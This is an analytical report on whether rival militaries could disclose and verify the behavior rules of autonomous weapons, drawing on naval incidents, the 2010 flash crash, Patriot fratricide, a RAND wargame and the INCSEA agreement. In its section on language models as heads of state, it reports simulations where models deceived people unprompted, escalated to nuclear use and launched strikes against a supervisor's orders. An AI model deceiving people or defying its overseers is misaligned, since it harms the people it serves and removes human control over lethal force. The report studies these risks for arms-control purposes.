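# Verifiable disclosure of autonomous system behavior rules between rival militaries

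## What would a military disclose, and to whom?

Militaries now use uncrewed boats, aircraft and ground vehicles that choose some of their own actions. Through verifiable disclosure of behavior rules, rival states could tell each other in advance how these machines will act, in a form the other side can check. The aim is to keep chance encounters, in peacetime or in a crisis, from turning violent when neither government wants that. Unlike a ban, disclosure would let each state keep its autonomous weapons, and it would do little against a government that wants a fight.

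Suppose that two uncrewed, armed patrol boats from rival navies meet at night in disputed water, and one moves closer. The navy that owns the other boat knows how it programmed its own vessel to react, but not whether the approaching boat will stop at 500 metres, at 50 or not at all, or what would make it open fire. The rival navy knows just as little about the boat it is approaching. If one boat shoots, the other side's government has to guess whether the shot was an order, a malfunction, or a program following instructions written months earlier for a different situation. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes this ambiguity as a danger in its own right, because a state may respond to an accident as if it were a signal.

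Analysts call the result inadvertent escalation, meaning that a clash grows more serious although neither side meant it to. A later report from the same think tank, CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), distinguishes "accidental" escalation, which starts from an unplanned incident, from "inadvertent" escalation, in which a planned action has consequences its planners did not foresee, as when Germany marched through Belgium in 1914 and brought Britain into the war.

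In September 2026, a Ukrainian Sargan-3000 boat with a heavy machine gun sank a Russian Zafir attack boat in the Black Sea. This was the first recorded fight between uncrewed vessels, according to Sutton (2026) in *World’s First Naval Drone Duel Results In Ukrainian Success*. The two states were already at war, so the fight could do little to escalate the conflict. It is also weak evidence about autonomy, because Russian boats of this kind work closely with aerial drones that can oversee and control them and extend their radio range.

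A peacetime case from the same year is closer to the problem. On 16 June a Lightfish, a small autonomous boat made by the California company Seasats, approached a Chinese guided-missile destroyer about 105 kilometres northwest of the Philippine island of Luzon and filmed it. The Straits Times' *Commercial sea drone captures footage of Chinese warship in Philippine waters* (2026) carries the account from Reuters, which verified the video. The boat belonged to a company, not a navy, but the destroyer's officers, if they noticed it, had no way to know how close it would come. Seasats says its boats have met Chinese warships many times and often go unnoticed because of their low profile.

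### Who, or what, is steering

An uncrewed system is a vehicle with nobody aboard. It is remotely piloted if a person steers it over a radio or satellite link, and autonomous if it chooses some of its actions after activation without further human input. Many vehicles can operate either way, including the US Navy's Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a 16-foot boat that took part in its first live-fire exercise in July 2026. Operators can drive it by hand or give it a target to follow by radar, and they can run it alone or in a swarm (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*).

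These modes look the same from another ship. CNAS concluded in 2024 that autonomous weapons would be essentially indistinguishable from remotely piloted ones, because autonomy is mostly a matter of software. Sometimes an observer cannot even tell whether the vehicle is uncrewed. A new Chinese mine-warfare boat has both a remotely operated weapon mount and a cockpit for an optional crew, according to *Chinese Mine Warfare Surface Drone (USV)* (2026) on the naval analysis site Covert Shores.

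Navies also volunteer little, and at present a rival learns only that an uncrewed vessel exists. On 8 October 2026, the carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* and its escorts became the first American carrier group to deploy with a medium-sized uncrewed surface vessel. Navy spokespersons did not clarify which model had sailed when Vincent asked (*US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*, 2026).

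### Rules, disclosure and verification

Every military gives its forces rules of engagement, which are orders on when and how they may use force. Those orders are for people, who interpret them. A behavior rule is a narrower, stated limit on what a particular system will do, such as how close it will approach or when it may fire. Disclosure means telling a rival all or part of a behavior rule. Verification is how one state checks that another's declaration is true or that its promise has been kept.

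Together, these disclosures would form a confidence-building measure, a step, usually voluntary, that reduces misunderstanding between rivals without limiting their arsenals. Such measures date from the Cold War, and Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes them as based on a shared interest in avoiding accidental and inadvertent war. They usually take one of four forms: exchanges of information, inspections and observers, "rules of the road" for military operations, and restraints on readiness and operations. A disclosed behavior rule starts as an exchange of information. It becomes a rule of the road if both sides adopt it, and if they want proof, they need something like an inspection.

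CNAS argued in 2024 that even voluntary measures need verification when the states involved have little trust in each other, as with the United States and China. A promise that nobody can check invites suspicion of violations, "real or imagined", and a suspected violation can leave relations worse than no promise at all.

### A patrol vessel with three rules

An invented example makes the rest easier to follow. A navy operates an armed, uncrewed patrol vessel in waters that a rival also patrols, and it declares three rules:

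1. The vessel stays 500 metres from crewed warships.
2. It fires only if fired upon.
3. If it loses its control link for ten minutes, it leaves the area.

No navy has declared these rules for an actual vessel, but each addresses a real concern. Declaring the distance rule would have told the Chinese destroyer's crew what to expect from a boat like the Lightfish. The firing rule is what CNAS called a "shoot-second posture" in 2021. If every state adopted and followed it, no autonomous system would fire the first shot at another.

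The lost-link rule applies when nobody can call a vessel back. Militaries want autonomy partly so that vehicles can carry on when an enemy jams their communications. But if a government agrees to a ceasefire while its boats are cut off, it may have no way to tell them to stop. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*, a trade-press article from November 2026, raises the related question of what happens to the American carrier group's drones if the ship controlling them is lost.

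### Four levels of disclosure

A navy could reveal very different amounts about the same rule. The figures for the exact thresholds below are invented too.

| Level of disclosure | The distance rule | The firing rule |
|---|---|---|
| General principle | "Our vessels keep a safe distance." | "Our vessels use force only in self-defence." |
| Outer limit on behavior | Never closer than 500 metres to a crewed warship | Never fires first |
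| Exact trigger thresholds | Turns away at 900 metres once radar and camera agree that the contact is a warship | Returns fire after detecting two shots from the same bearing within five seconds |
| Code or model | The navigation software and the model that recognises warships | The fire-control software and the model that detects gunfire |

A state gives up almost nothing by announcing general principles, and nobody can catch it breaking them. They are also of little use to an officer on watch, who needs to know what distance counts as safe. An outer limit gives the officer a number while letting the owner keep the real margin secret. If the owner declares that the vessel will come no closer than 500 metres and it in fact turns away at 900, the declaration is still honest. All three of the patrol vessel's declared rules are outer limits.

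Exact thresholds are more informative but much more dangerous to disclose. A rival who knows that a vessel returns fire only after two shots can fire once without being shot at.

How much a rival learns from being given all the code depends on the kind of software. Horowitz distinguishes rule-based systems, which derive their behavior from elaborate if/then instructions, from machine learning, in which a model works from patterns in data. In a rule-based program, an engineer might find the line that sets the distance at 500 metres. A trained model that decides whether a contact is a warship is a very large set of numbers, with no line specifying what it will classify as a warship, so the rival could have the entire file and still not know how the vessel will act.

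### Three audiences

How much a navy would reveal also depends on the audience. A public declaration reaches everybody, including allies, domestic critics and third parties who might use it against the vessel. Its advantage is that a state can make it alone. CNAS compared such a unilateral statement to a driver announcing which side of the road he will use, which works as long as the other drivers also want to avoid a crash.

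A private channel between the two militaries allows more detail. Officers can ask what a rule means and get an answer, and neither side has to look tough for its own public. But such channels tend to fail when relations are worst. CNAS observed in March 2024 that Beijing seemed to treat military links with Washington as a reward for better American behavior, even though they may be most valuable when relations are at their lowest point.

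The remaining audience is a neutral inspector, whom both sides allow to see more than they would show each other and who reports only a verdict. The patrol vessel's owner might let an inspector examine the software and tell the rival only that the 500-metre limit is in it. Finding an inspector whom both governments accept would be hard. One small point in the idea's favor is that China has preferred multilateral verification to bilateral arrangements, according to CNAS, which draws on a study of Chinese arms-control policy. The same study found that China tends to see trust as a precondition for verification, while Western governments usually hope that verification will produce trust.

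A navy could disclose a different level of detail to each audience. It could publish the principle, give the rival the outer limits in private, and show the code only to the inspector.

### Installed, obeyed, lasting

A government that says it has "verified" a rule could mean any of three things, and evidence for one may be useless for the others.

The declared rule may differ from the one installed. The navy may have announced a limit of 500 metres but loaded software that permits 200. It may be lying, or it may have lost track of what is installed, since a large fleet may carry several versions of a program at once.

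A military may sincerely declare a rule that its system does not always obey. A vessel's software may contain the correct distance limit, but the vessel may still pass a warship at 300 metres because its camera system misidentified the warship as a freighter in fog. The owner may not know that this will happen. CNAS pointed out that autonomous systems, even those that run on fixed rules, can be so complex that the people who deploy them do not fully understand what they will do in some situations.

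A disclosed rule may not stay in force, because the system's owner can load new software or decide that the promise no longer suits it. The measures CNAS recommended for the United States and China would let either side exempt its uncrewed systems at any time from everything except the limits on nuclear weapons. Some systems may also change without a decision by their owner. Puscas notes in *AI and International Security*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, that AI systems differ in how far they adapt and learn, and that the risks they pose can change accordingly.

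Suppose the rival's ships record forty meetings with the patrol vessel over a year, and it never comes closer than 500 metres. That is decent evidence that the vessel obeys the distance rule in ordinary conditions. The meetings provide no evidence about the firing rule, because nobody fired. CNAS similarly says that a rival can check a system's position and day-to-day conduct, but probably cannot check the rules it will follow in extreme circumstances, including whether it will respond to an attack or a close approach with lethal force.

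The lost-link rule falls between the two because a rival can watch the vessel leave but cannot easily tell whether the link failed or an operator recalled it. An inspector who reads the software can confirm that all three rules are installed today, but cannot learn from it how well the camera works in fog or what the navy will load next week.

### What changes when nobody is aboard

A rival cannot read a crewed warship's orders or an autonomous system's programming, but it can assume more about the crew. Officers on one ship know that officers on another can be hailed by radio, learned the same rules for avoiding collisions, and want to survive. They cannot safely assume any of this about a program. CNAS said arms control faces a major hurdle because programming cannot be seen from outside, though it added that the resulting behavior can be observed.

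Programs can also change faster than crews. A crewed ship can receive new orders within minutes too, but training and habits take longer to change, and a captain may question an order that contradicts last month's. A software update can alter every vessel of a type on the same afternoon, with no visible change to the vessels. What the rival learned from those forty meetings may then no longer apply.

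The hardest difference is that a human commander can act on the intent behind guidance such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war" (an example from CNAS). An autonomous system follows its programming even when the rules no longer make sense or conflict with what its commander would want. If a rival frigate fired a warning shot into the sea well ahead of the patrol vessel, a human captain would recognise the gesture and probably turn away. A program whose firing rule classes any nearby gunfire as an attack would shoot back, in full compliance with the declared rule.

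CNAS also wrote in 2021 that even the most advanced AI could not understand broad guidance. Current language models handle loosely worded instructions well, but a boat that runs on fixed rules still cannot. Putting a more capable model aboard might prevent the mistake with the warning shot. It would also make disclosure harder, because the vessel's conduct would depend on the model's judgment and three short rules could no longer describe it. With fixed rules, a navy could, at least in principle, give its rival a reliable account of what the program will do, which it cannot do for a captain under pressure.

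## Can autonomous systems escalate a clash that nobody intended?

Two programs that follow fixed, easily described rules can together produce an outcome that neither owner wanted. In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were each asking millions of dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology text, while used copies started at $35.54. The biologist Michael Eisen, whose laboratory wanted to buy a copy, tracked the prices for about a week and worked out the cause. The AI Incident Database's *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011) reproduces his account.

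Once a day a seller called profnath reset its price to 0.9983 times the price of its competitor, bordeebook. A few hours later bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Both rules make commercial sense. Eisen guessed that profnath had the book and wanted to be the cheapest by a few cents. Bordeebook probably had no copy and was relying on its good customer ratings to sell the book for more than it would then have to pay another seller for it.

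Together, the two multipliers raised both prices by about 27% each day, since 0.9983 times 1.270589 is about 1.268. At that rate, a book priced at $135 passes $23 million after 51 daily rounds, or about seven weeks. Eisen noted a price of $3,536,675.57 one evening, and eight more rounds lead to the peak of $23,698,655.93, which bordeebook's copy reached on 18 April. Somebody then noticed, and profnath's price dropped to $106.23 the next day. Bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97.

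Profnath's rule, taken alone, could only ever undercut a competitor, and profnath still ended up asking millions for a textbook.

### The condition for a spiral

Suppose two sides each respond to the other's last action with one that is stronger or weaker by a fixed factor, *a* for one side and *b* for the other. Each full round then multiplies the strength of each side's actions by *a* × *b*. The actions grow stronger every round if this product is above 1, fade away if it is below 1, and continue at the same level if it is exactly 1.

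A military version, with invented numbers, might begin with a fault. The armed patrol vessel from the earlier example meets a rival's uncrewed boat, which fires ten rounds by mistake. The rival's program returns 0.8 rounds for every round it detects. In one case the patrol vessel's program returns 1.5 rounds for each, and in the other 1.1. (The fractions are averages.)

| | Vessel returns 1.5 (product 1.2) | Vessel returns 1.1 (product 0.88) |
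|---|---|---|
| Rival's first burst, by mistake | 10 | 10 |
| Vessel's first answer | 15 | 11 |
| Rival's second burst | 12 | 8.8 |
| Vessel's second answer | 18 | 9.7 |
| Rival's third burst | 14.4 | 7.7 |
| Rival's eleventh burst | 62 | 2.8 |

The fading exchange is not harmless either, since the two boats fire about 175 rounds before it dies out.

Neither navy can tell in advance which column it is in. The rival knows that its own boat returns less fire than it receives, so it would find nothing wrong in its own software. To be sure that the product is below 1, it has to know that the patrol vessel returns fewer than 1.25 rounds for each one received, but it does not need the exact figure. If the vessel's owner declared an upper limit of 1.2, the rival could calculate that the product is at most 0.96. If both navies promised never to return more fire than they received, the product could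 not exceed 1, whatever the exact settings.

That holds only if the boats count incoming fire correctly. Suppose both navies honestly declare and install a multiple of 0.9, so the product is 0.81, but each boat's sensors overcount incoming rounds by a quarter. Each boat then returns 1.125 rounds for every round actually fired at it, and the product becomes about 1.27, the same growth that took the fly book's price into the millions.

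Real engagement rules are more likely to set a trigger for firing than to multiply whatever the other side does. Two boats that each fire only if fired upon will never start a fight unless something goes wrong. But once they are shooting, each is under fire, and neither has a rule that would make it stop. The patrol vessel's three declared rules also lack a condition for ceasing fire.

Eisen could reconstruct both sellers' rules because their prices were public and changed every day. Firing rules leave no such record in peacetime.

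### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented case of programs driving one another is the 2010 flash crash in the US stock market. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulate American shares and futures, reconstructed it almost second by second in a joint report. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited version of their summary.

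Traders were already nervous that afternoon about Greek government debt. In the market for E-Mini futures, contracts that track the S&P 500 share index, standing offers to buy had shrunk by 55% since the morning. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it finished in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of this size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that did consider price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

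High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought the first batch. These firms rarely hold many contracts for long, and they sold heavily between 2:41 and 2:44. Their trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, even though other buyers had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales. The price fell about 3% in four minutes.

Then the fast traders began passing contracts back and forth among themselves. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The price dropped another 1.7%.

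At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the contracts trade, paused the market for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed no trades, according to the Institute for Financial Markets (2011). When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The fund's program kept selling as the price rose, until about 2:51.

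There was a separate crisis in individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their own pauses, and when a significant number withdrew at once, there was almost nobody left to buy. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges and the industry's regulator later cancelled the more than 20,000 trades that were furthest from normal prices.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied the trading records and concluded that the fast traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. *Preventing a flash war*, written by Brown, Gould and Hamilton for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, makes too strong a claim when it calls the high-frequency programs the primary drivers of the crash. In a later post for the LSE Business Review, a London School of Economics blog, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues added that the fast-trading firms had taken on little risk compared with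 the size of the sale they faced. A person chose to make that sale and chose the program that executed it, but the program's rule did not allow for how other programs would respond.

### No exchange, but slower machines

A navy cannot count on a five-second pause because, as the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law article points out, combat has no authority that can halt both sides the way a stock exchange halts its traders. The exchanges also cancelled their worst trades afterwards, which is impossible with a sunk ship. The article instead proposes a treaty requiring a "circuit breaker" in every military AI system. The breakers would pause or scale back offensive action when a shared measure of escalation, based on factors such as the number of combatants and the variety of weapons in use, rose too quickly. The article concedes that an aggressor might learn to stay just below the threshold.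 Each side would also have to believe that the other had installed its breaker, which raises the verification problem again.

However, war at sea has physical limits that an electronic market lacks. Boats take time to move. At 30 knots, a boat covers 500 metres in about half a minute and ten kilometres in about eleven minutes. Ammunition also runs out. If the patrol vessel carried 1,000 rounds, it would use them up during its fifteenth burst in the growing exchange shown in the table. Two boats caught in a spiral would probably sink or disarm each other within minutes. People would then decide what happened next, unless other machines joined in.

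These brakes are weaker in cyber warfare, electronic warfare and missile defence. In an article for Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation, Fukuda sorts autonomous systems by whether they move physically and by how fast they decide. In cyber and electronic warfare, an attack at machine speed leaves the defender little choice but to let its own programs respond. Missile defences also have to react faster than people can, though Fukuda considers them less worrying than offensive weapons. The closest military counterpart to the flash crash would be in these areas, rather than among drifting patrol boats.

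### The Patriot incidents of 2003

Automated weapons have already killed people their owners did not mean to attack. On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence crew shot down a British Tornado jet that their system had identified as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The crew were following the computer's recommendation and believed they were defending themselves, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. A Patriot later shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. The two incidents killed three airmen, and MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) describes a third in which an American jet fired on a Patriot radar.

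American Patriot units fired on targets eleven times during that phase of the war. Nine stopped ballistic missiles and the other two, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). Eleven engagements are too few to give a dependable error rate, but the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called the 18% rate unacceptable in its study of the crews' part in the incidents.

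Investigators found several causes besides the software. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded that the Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had more say in choosing targets. It also criticised poor identification equipment and the failure to combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors, SpaceNews reported. CNAS (2017), introducing a study by the Army psychologist John Hawley, described a complex mix of human and machine failures. Misidentification has continued with newer equipment. In December 2024 a US Navy ship mistook one of its own Super Hornets for a Houthi missile and shot it down over the Red Sea, according to New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI*. Both pilots ejected safely.

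None of this escalated, because the victims were on the same side and nobody suspected an attack. A rival may respond very differently to a similar mistake. In July 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship with the automated Aegis combat system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Washington called it an accident, while Ayatollah Khomeini called it a "barbaric massacre" and urged Iranians to go to the front and fight America. The Forge, an Australian defence website, cites the case to show how readily a government takes an error to be deliberate.

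The Patriot cases are good evidence that automated weapons misidentify targets and that crews go along with the mistakes. They don't show how two automated systems react to each other. No public record of a real clash yet shows this in any detail, so researchers have relied on wargames to study it.

### RAND's wargame

The best-known of these games comes from RAND, an American research organisation, which published the results in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). It was set in a future in which China dominated East Asia while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it, and all four countries had autonomous systems. The lead researcher, Yuna Wong, explained in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed lead to escalation at machine speed, and had also wondered whether robots might destroy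 each other without anybody caring.

In the game that Fukuda's article recounts, the United States opened with a cyberattack on a Chinese aircraft carrier to cut it off from China's AI decision-support system. Japan and the United States then held exercises around the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched. On the advice of its AI, China then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players could see no point in this, and the blockade failed.

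China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare, and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sank. When the allies sent uncrewed aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot them down. Japan and the United States decided this was intolerable and sank a Chinese submarine with its crew, causing the game's first deaths. China answered with a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets, which withdrew with casualties. China declared victory, and the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if play had continued.

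RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals meant to de-escalate. Wong said the machines had escalated in ways people "didn't expect and couldn't manage".

The sequence of moves supports a more modest conclusion. The machines contributed a blockade that the other side could not interpret and a series of targets that seemed safe to destroy without serious consequences, but Japan and the United States chose to sink the submarine. Unlike in the flash crash, two programs did not react to each other faster than anybody could follow. The game was also played only once, with one set of players, and another group might have stopped at the blockade.

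RAND's distinction between who decides and who is at risk is still useful. In its analysis, escalation is least likely when people decide and machines are at risk, and most likely when machines decide and people are at risk. An uncrewed, autonomous vessel can fall into the second category, because when it approaches a crewed warship, a machine is deciding and the rival's sailors are at risk.

### Language models as heads of state

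Another line of research replaces the human players with language models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises two of these studies. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues told five off-the-shelf models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to act as the military or foreign-policy decision-makers of rival nations. Each could send messages, negotiate trade agreements, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model worked out the consequences. All five decision-makers showed statistically significant escalation early on. Peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, but some escalation was sudden and hard to predict, and most models occasionally chose extreme violence or a nuclear strike.

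In 2025 Xu and colleagues found much the same in twelve newer models, including o1, o3-mini and Claude 3.5. The models sometimes took catastrophic actions or deceived people without being told to, and some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Models with stronger reasoning were no safer. AI companies have released several generations of models since, so these results are at best a rough guide to how current ones would play.

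Simulations in which AI plays national leaders provide very little evidence about when a drone would open fire. A simulated president reads a description of a crisis and picks a national policy from a list, while the program aboard a patrol vessel applies engagement rules to radar returns and camera images. The simulated president's tendency to choose nuclear war is no evidence of whether the vessel's program will mistake a flare for gunfire. Even as models of leaders, AI players need checking against human behavior. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues for calibrating them scientifically so that the field can move beyond anecdote.

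The simulations matter more if militaries let language models advise commanders in a crisis or control a vessel. The supervised nuclear strikes would then be the most relevant finding. A navy that declared that a model-controlled vessel "never fires first" would have to show that the model obeys this instruction under pressure, and models in Xu's simulations did not always obey explicit orders.

### When the casualty is a drone

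There is also evidence that uncrewed systems make crises safer. Political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg used wargames, surveys and discussions to compare how military players responded to losing a drone and losing a crewed aircraft in similar situations. The players retaliated less aggressively for the drone, according to The Forge.

A real case followed in 2019, when Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike but cancelled it less than an hour beforehand because he was concerned it would be disproportionate and lead to something worse. The United States carried out cyberattacks on Iranian radars and missile batteries instead. The Forge counts this as escalation into a new domain. It is at least as good an example of restraint, since the United States fired no missiles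 and nobody died, but that restraint depended on a person having time to reconsider.

The opposing worry is moral hazard, where leaders take bigger risks when no lives on their own side are at stake. *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, by the American naval research organisation CNA, suggests that uncrewed systems can make states more willing to escalate deliberately. It adds that states have not settled what counts as a serious act against such a system. When China seized an American underwater drone in 2016, it called the drone a hazard to navigation, while the United States called the seizure unlawful.

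Both effects can occur at once. If uncrewed patrols made incidents five times as common, but each incident were a quarter as likely to turn into a fight, the number of fights would still rise by 25%. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

An exchange between Iran and Israel in February 2018 grew more serious after a crewed craft was lost, as happened in RAND's game. An armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israeli airspace. Israel shot it down, then bombed the base it had come from. During the raid, Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16. Israel responded with strikes on Syrian air defences and on military positions near Damascus, and the fighting stopped only after Russia intervened. A rule that keeps armed machines away from crewed ships is therefore more valuable than a rule about how the machines treat each other.

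Historians have found few wars that began by accident. Incidents between rivals are common, and governments that do not want a war usually find a way to avoid one. This record is reassuring about what happens after two drones have sunk each other, but less so about what happens during the fight, because in past incidents people made each decision and could stop. For now, the claim that autonomy makes war more likely rests mainly on argument and illustration. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, complains in *Algorithmic Stability* that researchers had barely tested it.

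### Which escalation could disclosure prevent?

Disclosure can help most when both machines work as designed and the danger comes from how their rules interact. Either navy could then remove the danger in peacetime by changing its own software, if it knew a limit on what the other's software would do. A distance limit and a promise not to fire first make a fight less likely to start. But whether a fight grows depends on how much fire each boat returns and when it stops, so a cap on return fire and a rule for breaking off would also be worth declaring.

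Disclosure could also reduce guesswork among officers, and the CSIS study includes a rare experiment on something close to this. In 2023, its researchers put 29 people, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, in charge of a fictional state facing a nuclear-armed rival. They randomly assigned the players to one of two intelligence estimates, one in which the extent of the rival's military AI was known and one in which it was not. The rival's moves followed a script and grew more violent in each of three rounds.

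The two groups behaved alike in most respects. They chose a similar mix of diplomacy and pressure, and they rated the risk of nuclear war about the same. But in the last round, after large conventional attacks, players who did not know about the rival's AI chose a more aggressive conventional response, while informed players kept to limited strikes. In the opening round, medium-strength moves to probe the rival made up 60% of the uninformed players' choices, compared with 36% of the informed players' choices.

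This evidence is encouraging but weak. CSIS reports six main comparisons, and only the last-round response differed significantly. If knowing about the rival's AI made no difference, six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would have about a one-in-four chance of producing at least one significant result. The players' information also came from their own intelligence service and described the rival's AI in general. None of them received a rival's declaration about a particular boat or had to decide whether to believe it.

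Disclosing rules would do much less to prevent misidentification. The Patriot crews already had a rule against shooting down friendly jets, and publishing it would not have saved the Tornado. A published rule might help afterwards, because the system's owner could point out that the shot broke the rule and was therefore probably a malfunction. But a suspicious rival could just as easily conclude that the rule had been a lie.

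Disclosure may do harm when a provocation is deliberate. In 2023, a Russian pilot tried to dump fuel on an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and collided with it. He probably assumed that damage to a machine would bring no serious military response. A public promise that a drone never fires first would confirm that assumption for the next pilot, at least as long as he did not open fire himself.

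## What did incidents-at-sea agreements achieve, and do they cover uncrewed systems?

For much of the 1960s, American and Soviet crews deliberately provoked each other by bumping ships, flying low over decks, aiming weapons in mock attacks and shining searchlights into ships' bridges. In the Sea of Japan, Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS *Walker* as it tried to stop them from disrupting flights from the carrier *Hornet*. On 25 May 1968, a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several close passes of the carrier *Essex*, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea while attempting another, killing its whole crew. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, counts these among the events that led to INCSEA, the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on preventing incidents on and over the high seas.

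Washington proposed talks in March 1968, but Moscow accepted only in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Earlier in 1970, the Soviet navy had held an exercise with more than 200 ships. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (2012), a study by Redden and Saunders for the US National Defense University, concludes that both sides wanted a deal probably mainly because they feared escalation. A Soviet interpreter said privately during the talks that the navy's leaders doubted whether some young captains had the maturity or ship-handling skill for command. So Moscow wanted a deal partly because it was unsure what its own ships would do, and a navy with autonomous vessels may come to have the same doubt.

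Naval staffs negotiated the agreement in only two sessions of nine days each, away from political attention, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed it in Moscow on 25 May 1972, during President Nixon's visit.

### What the two navies promised

INCSEA mostly regulates how ships and aircraft move near each other. Ships must stay well clear of each other to avoid any risk of collision, must not hinder the other side's formations, and must keep out of the way of ships launching aircraft or taking on supplies. A ship may follow and watch another but may not endanger or "embarrass" it. No ship may simulate an attack by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, launch objects toward it, or shine lights at its bridge. Pilots may not stage mock attacks or perform aerobatics over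 the other side's ships. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) sets out these terms alongside those of related agreements.

Other provisions deal with sharing information. Each navy normally broadcasts a radio warning to mariners three to five days before any action that could endanger ships or aircraft. After an incident, the navies exchange information through their attachés, the officers posted to each other's capitals. Delegations meet once a year to review how the agreement is working.

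Ships must also use standard signals to announce what they are doing, which is already a small system of disclosure. Twelve NATO members, including the United States, signed agreements of this kind with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. The British agreement, published as the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement concerning the Prevention of Incidents at Sea beyond the Territorial Sea* (1987), has a table of coded signals. RT7 with a number means that the ship will approach the other ship's starboard side to a distance of that many hundreds of metres. UY10 means that the ship is only checking its gunnery systems, so that the other side does not mistake a turning gun for a threat. These signals cover a ship's actions over the next few minutes, but not its standing orders.

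Neither navy needed inspectors, because the other side's crew can see every banned act. A crew that sees a gun aimed at its ship can photograph it and send the picture to the attaché. The agreement does not limit the size, weapons or structure of either fleet, and neither side had to reveal its rules of engagement. A Soviet captain could sail with secret orders about when to open fire and still comply, as long as he manoeuvred safely and aimed at nobody. The naval historian Winkler writes in *Trust Began with a Lie* that before the first yearly review, in 1973, Vice Admiral J.P. Weinel told the American delegation to take no interest in secrets of any kind.

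### A hundred incidents a year, then forty

Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from a hundred a year to forty within two years. His only source is a 2009 article in the journal *China Security* by Eric McVadon, a retired American rear admiral who was arguing for a similar agreement with China. Pedrozo does not say who counted the incidents or what qualified as one. According to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, a notice of Winkler's history of the subject, the book lists some 250 hostile encounters from the Cold War. Three years at a hundred incidents a year would exceed that total, so Pedrozo's figure presumably includes many minor cases.

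Even if the count is right, the agreement may explain only part of the decline. Redden and Saunders note that incidents had already dropped markedly from late 1968 through 1969, without an agreement, before rising again in 1970. Governments are most likely to negotiate after a bad period, when a count that varies this much may well fall anyway. Relations between Washington and Moscow were also improving at the time. American forces left Vietnam in 1973, and their part in that war had been one reason the two fleets operated so close together.

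The navies' behavior under strain is a better sign. In October 1973, during the Yom Kippur War, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides. Pedrozo, who is not enthusiastic about such agreements, says no serious incidents occurred and gives INCSEA part of the credit.

### Complaints that worked, and a collision that was no accident

On 1 September 1983 the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007, west of Sakhalin. Its navy then tried to interfere with the American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the INCSEA channel. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, recalled the message as "cut it out" and said that the Soviets did. According to Winkler, the Soviet delegation discussed its navy's conduct openly at the 1984 annual review and tried hard to restore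 confidence. This account relies on the recollections of American officers, but a specific complaint followed by a specific change is better evidence of cause and effect than a fall in yearly incident totals.

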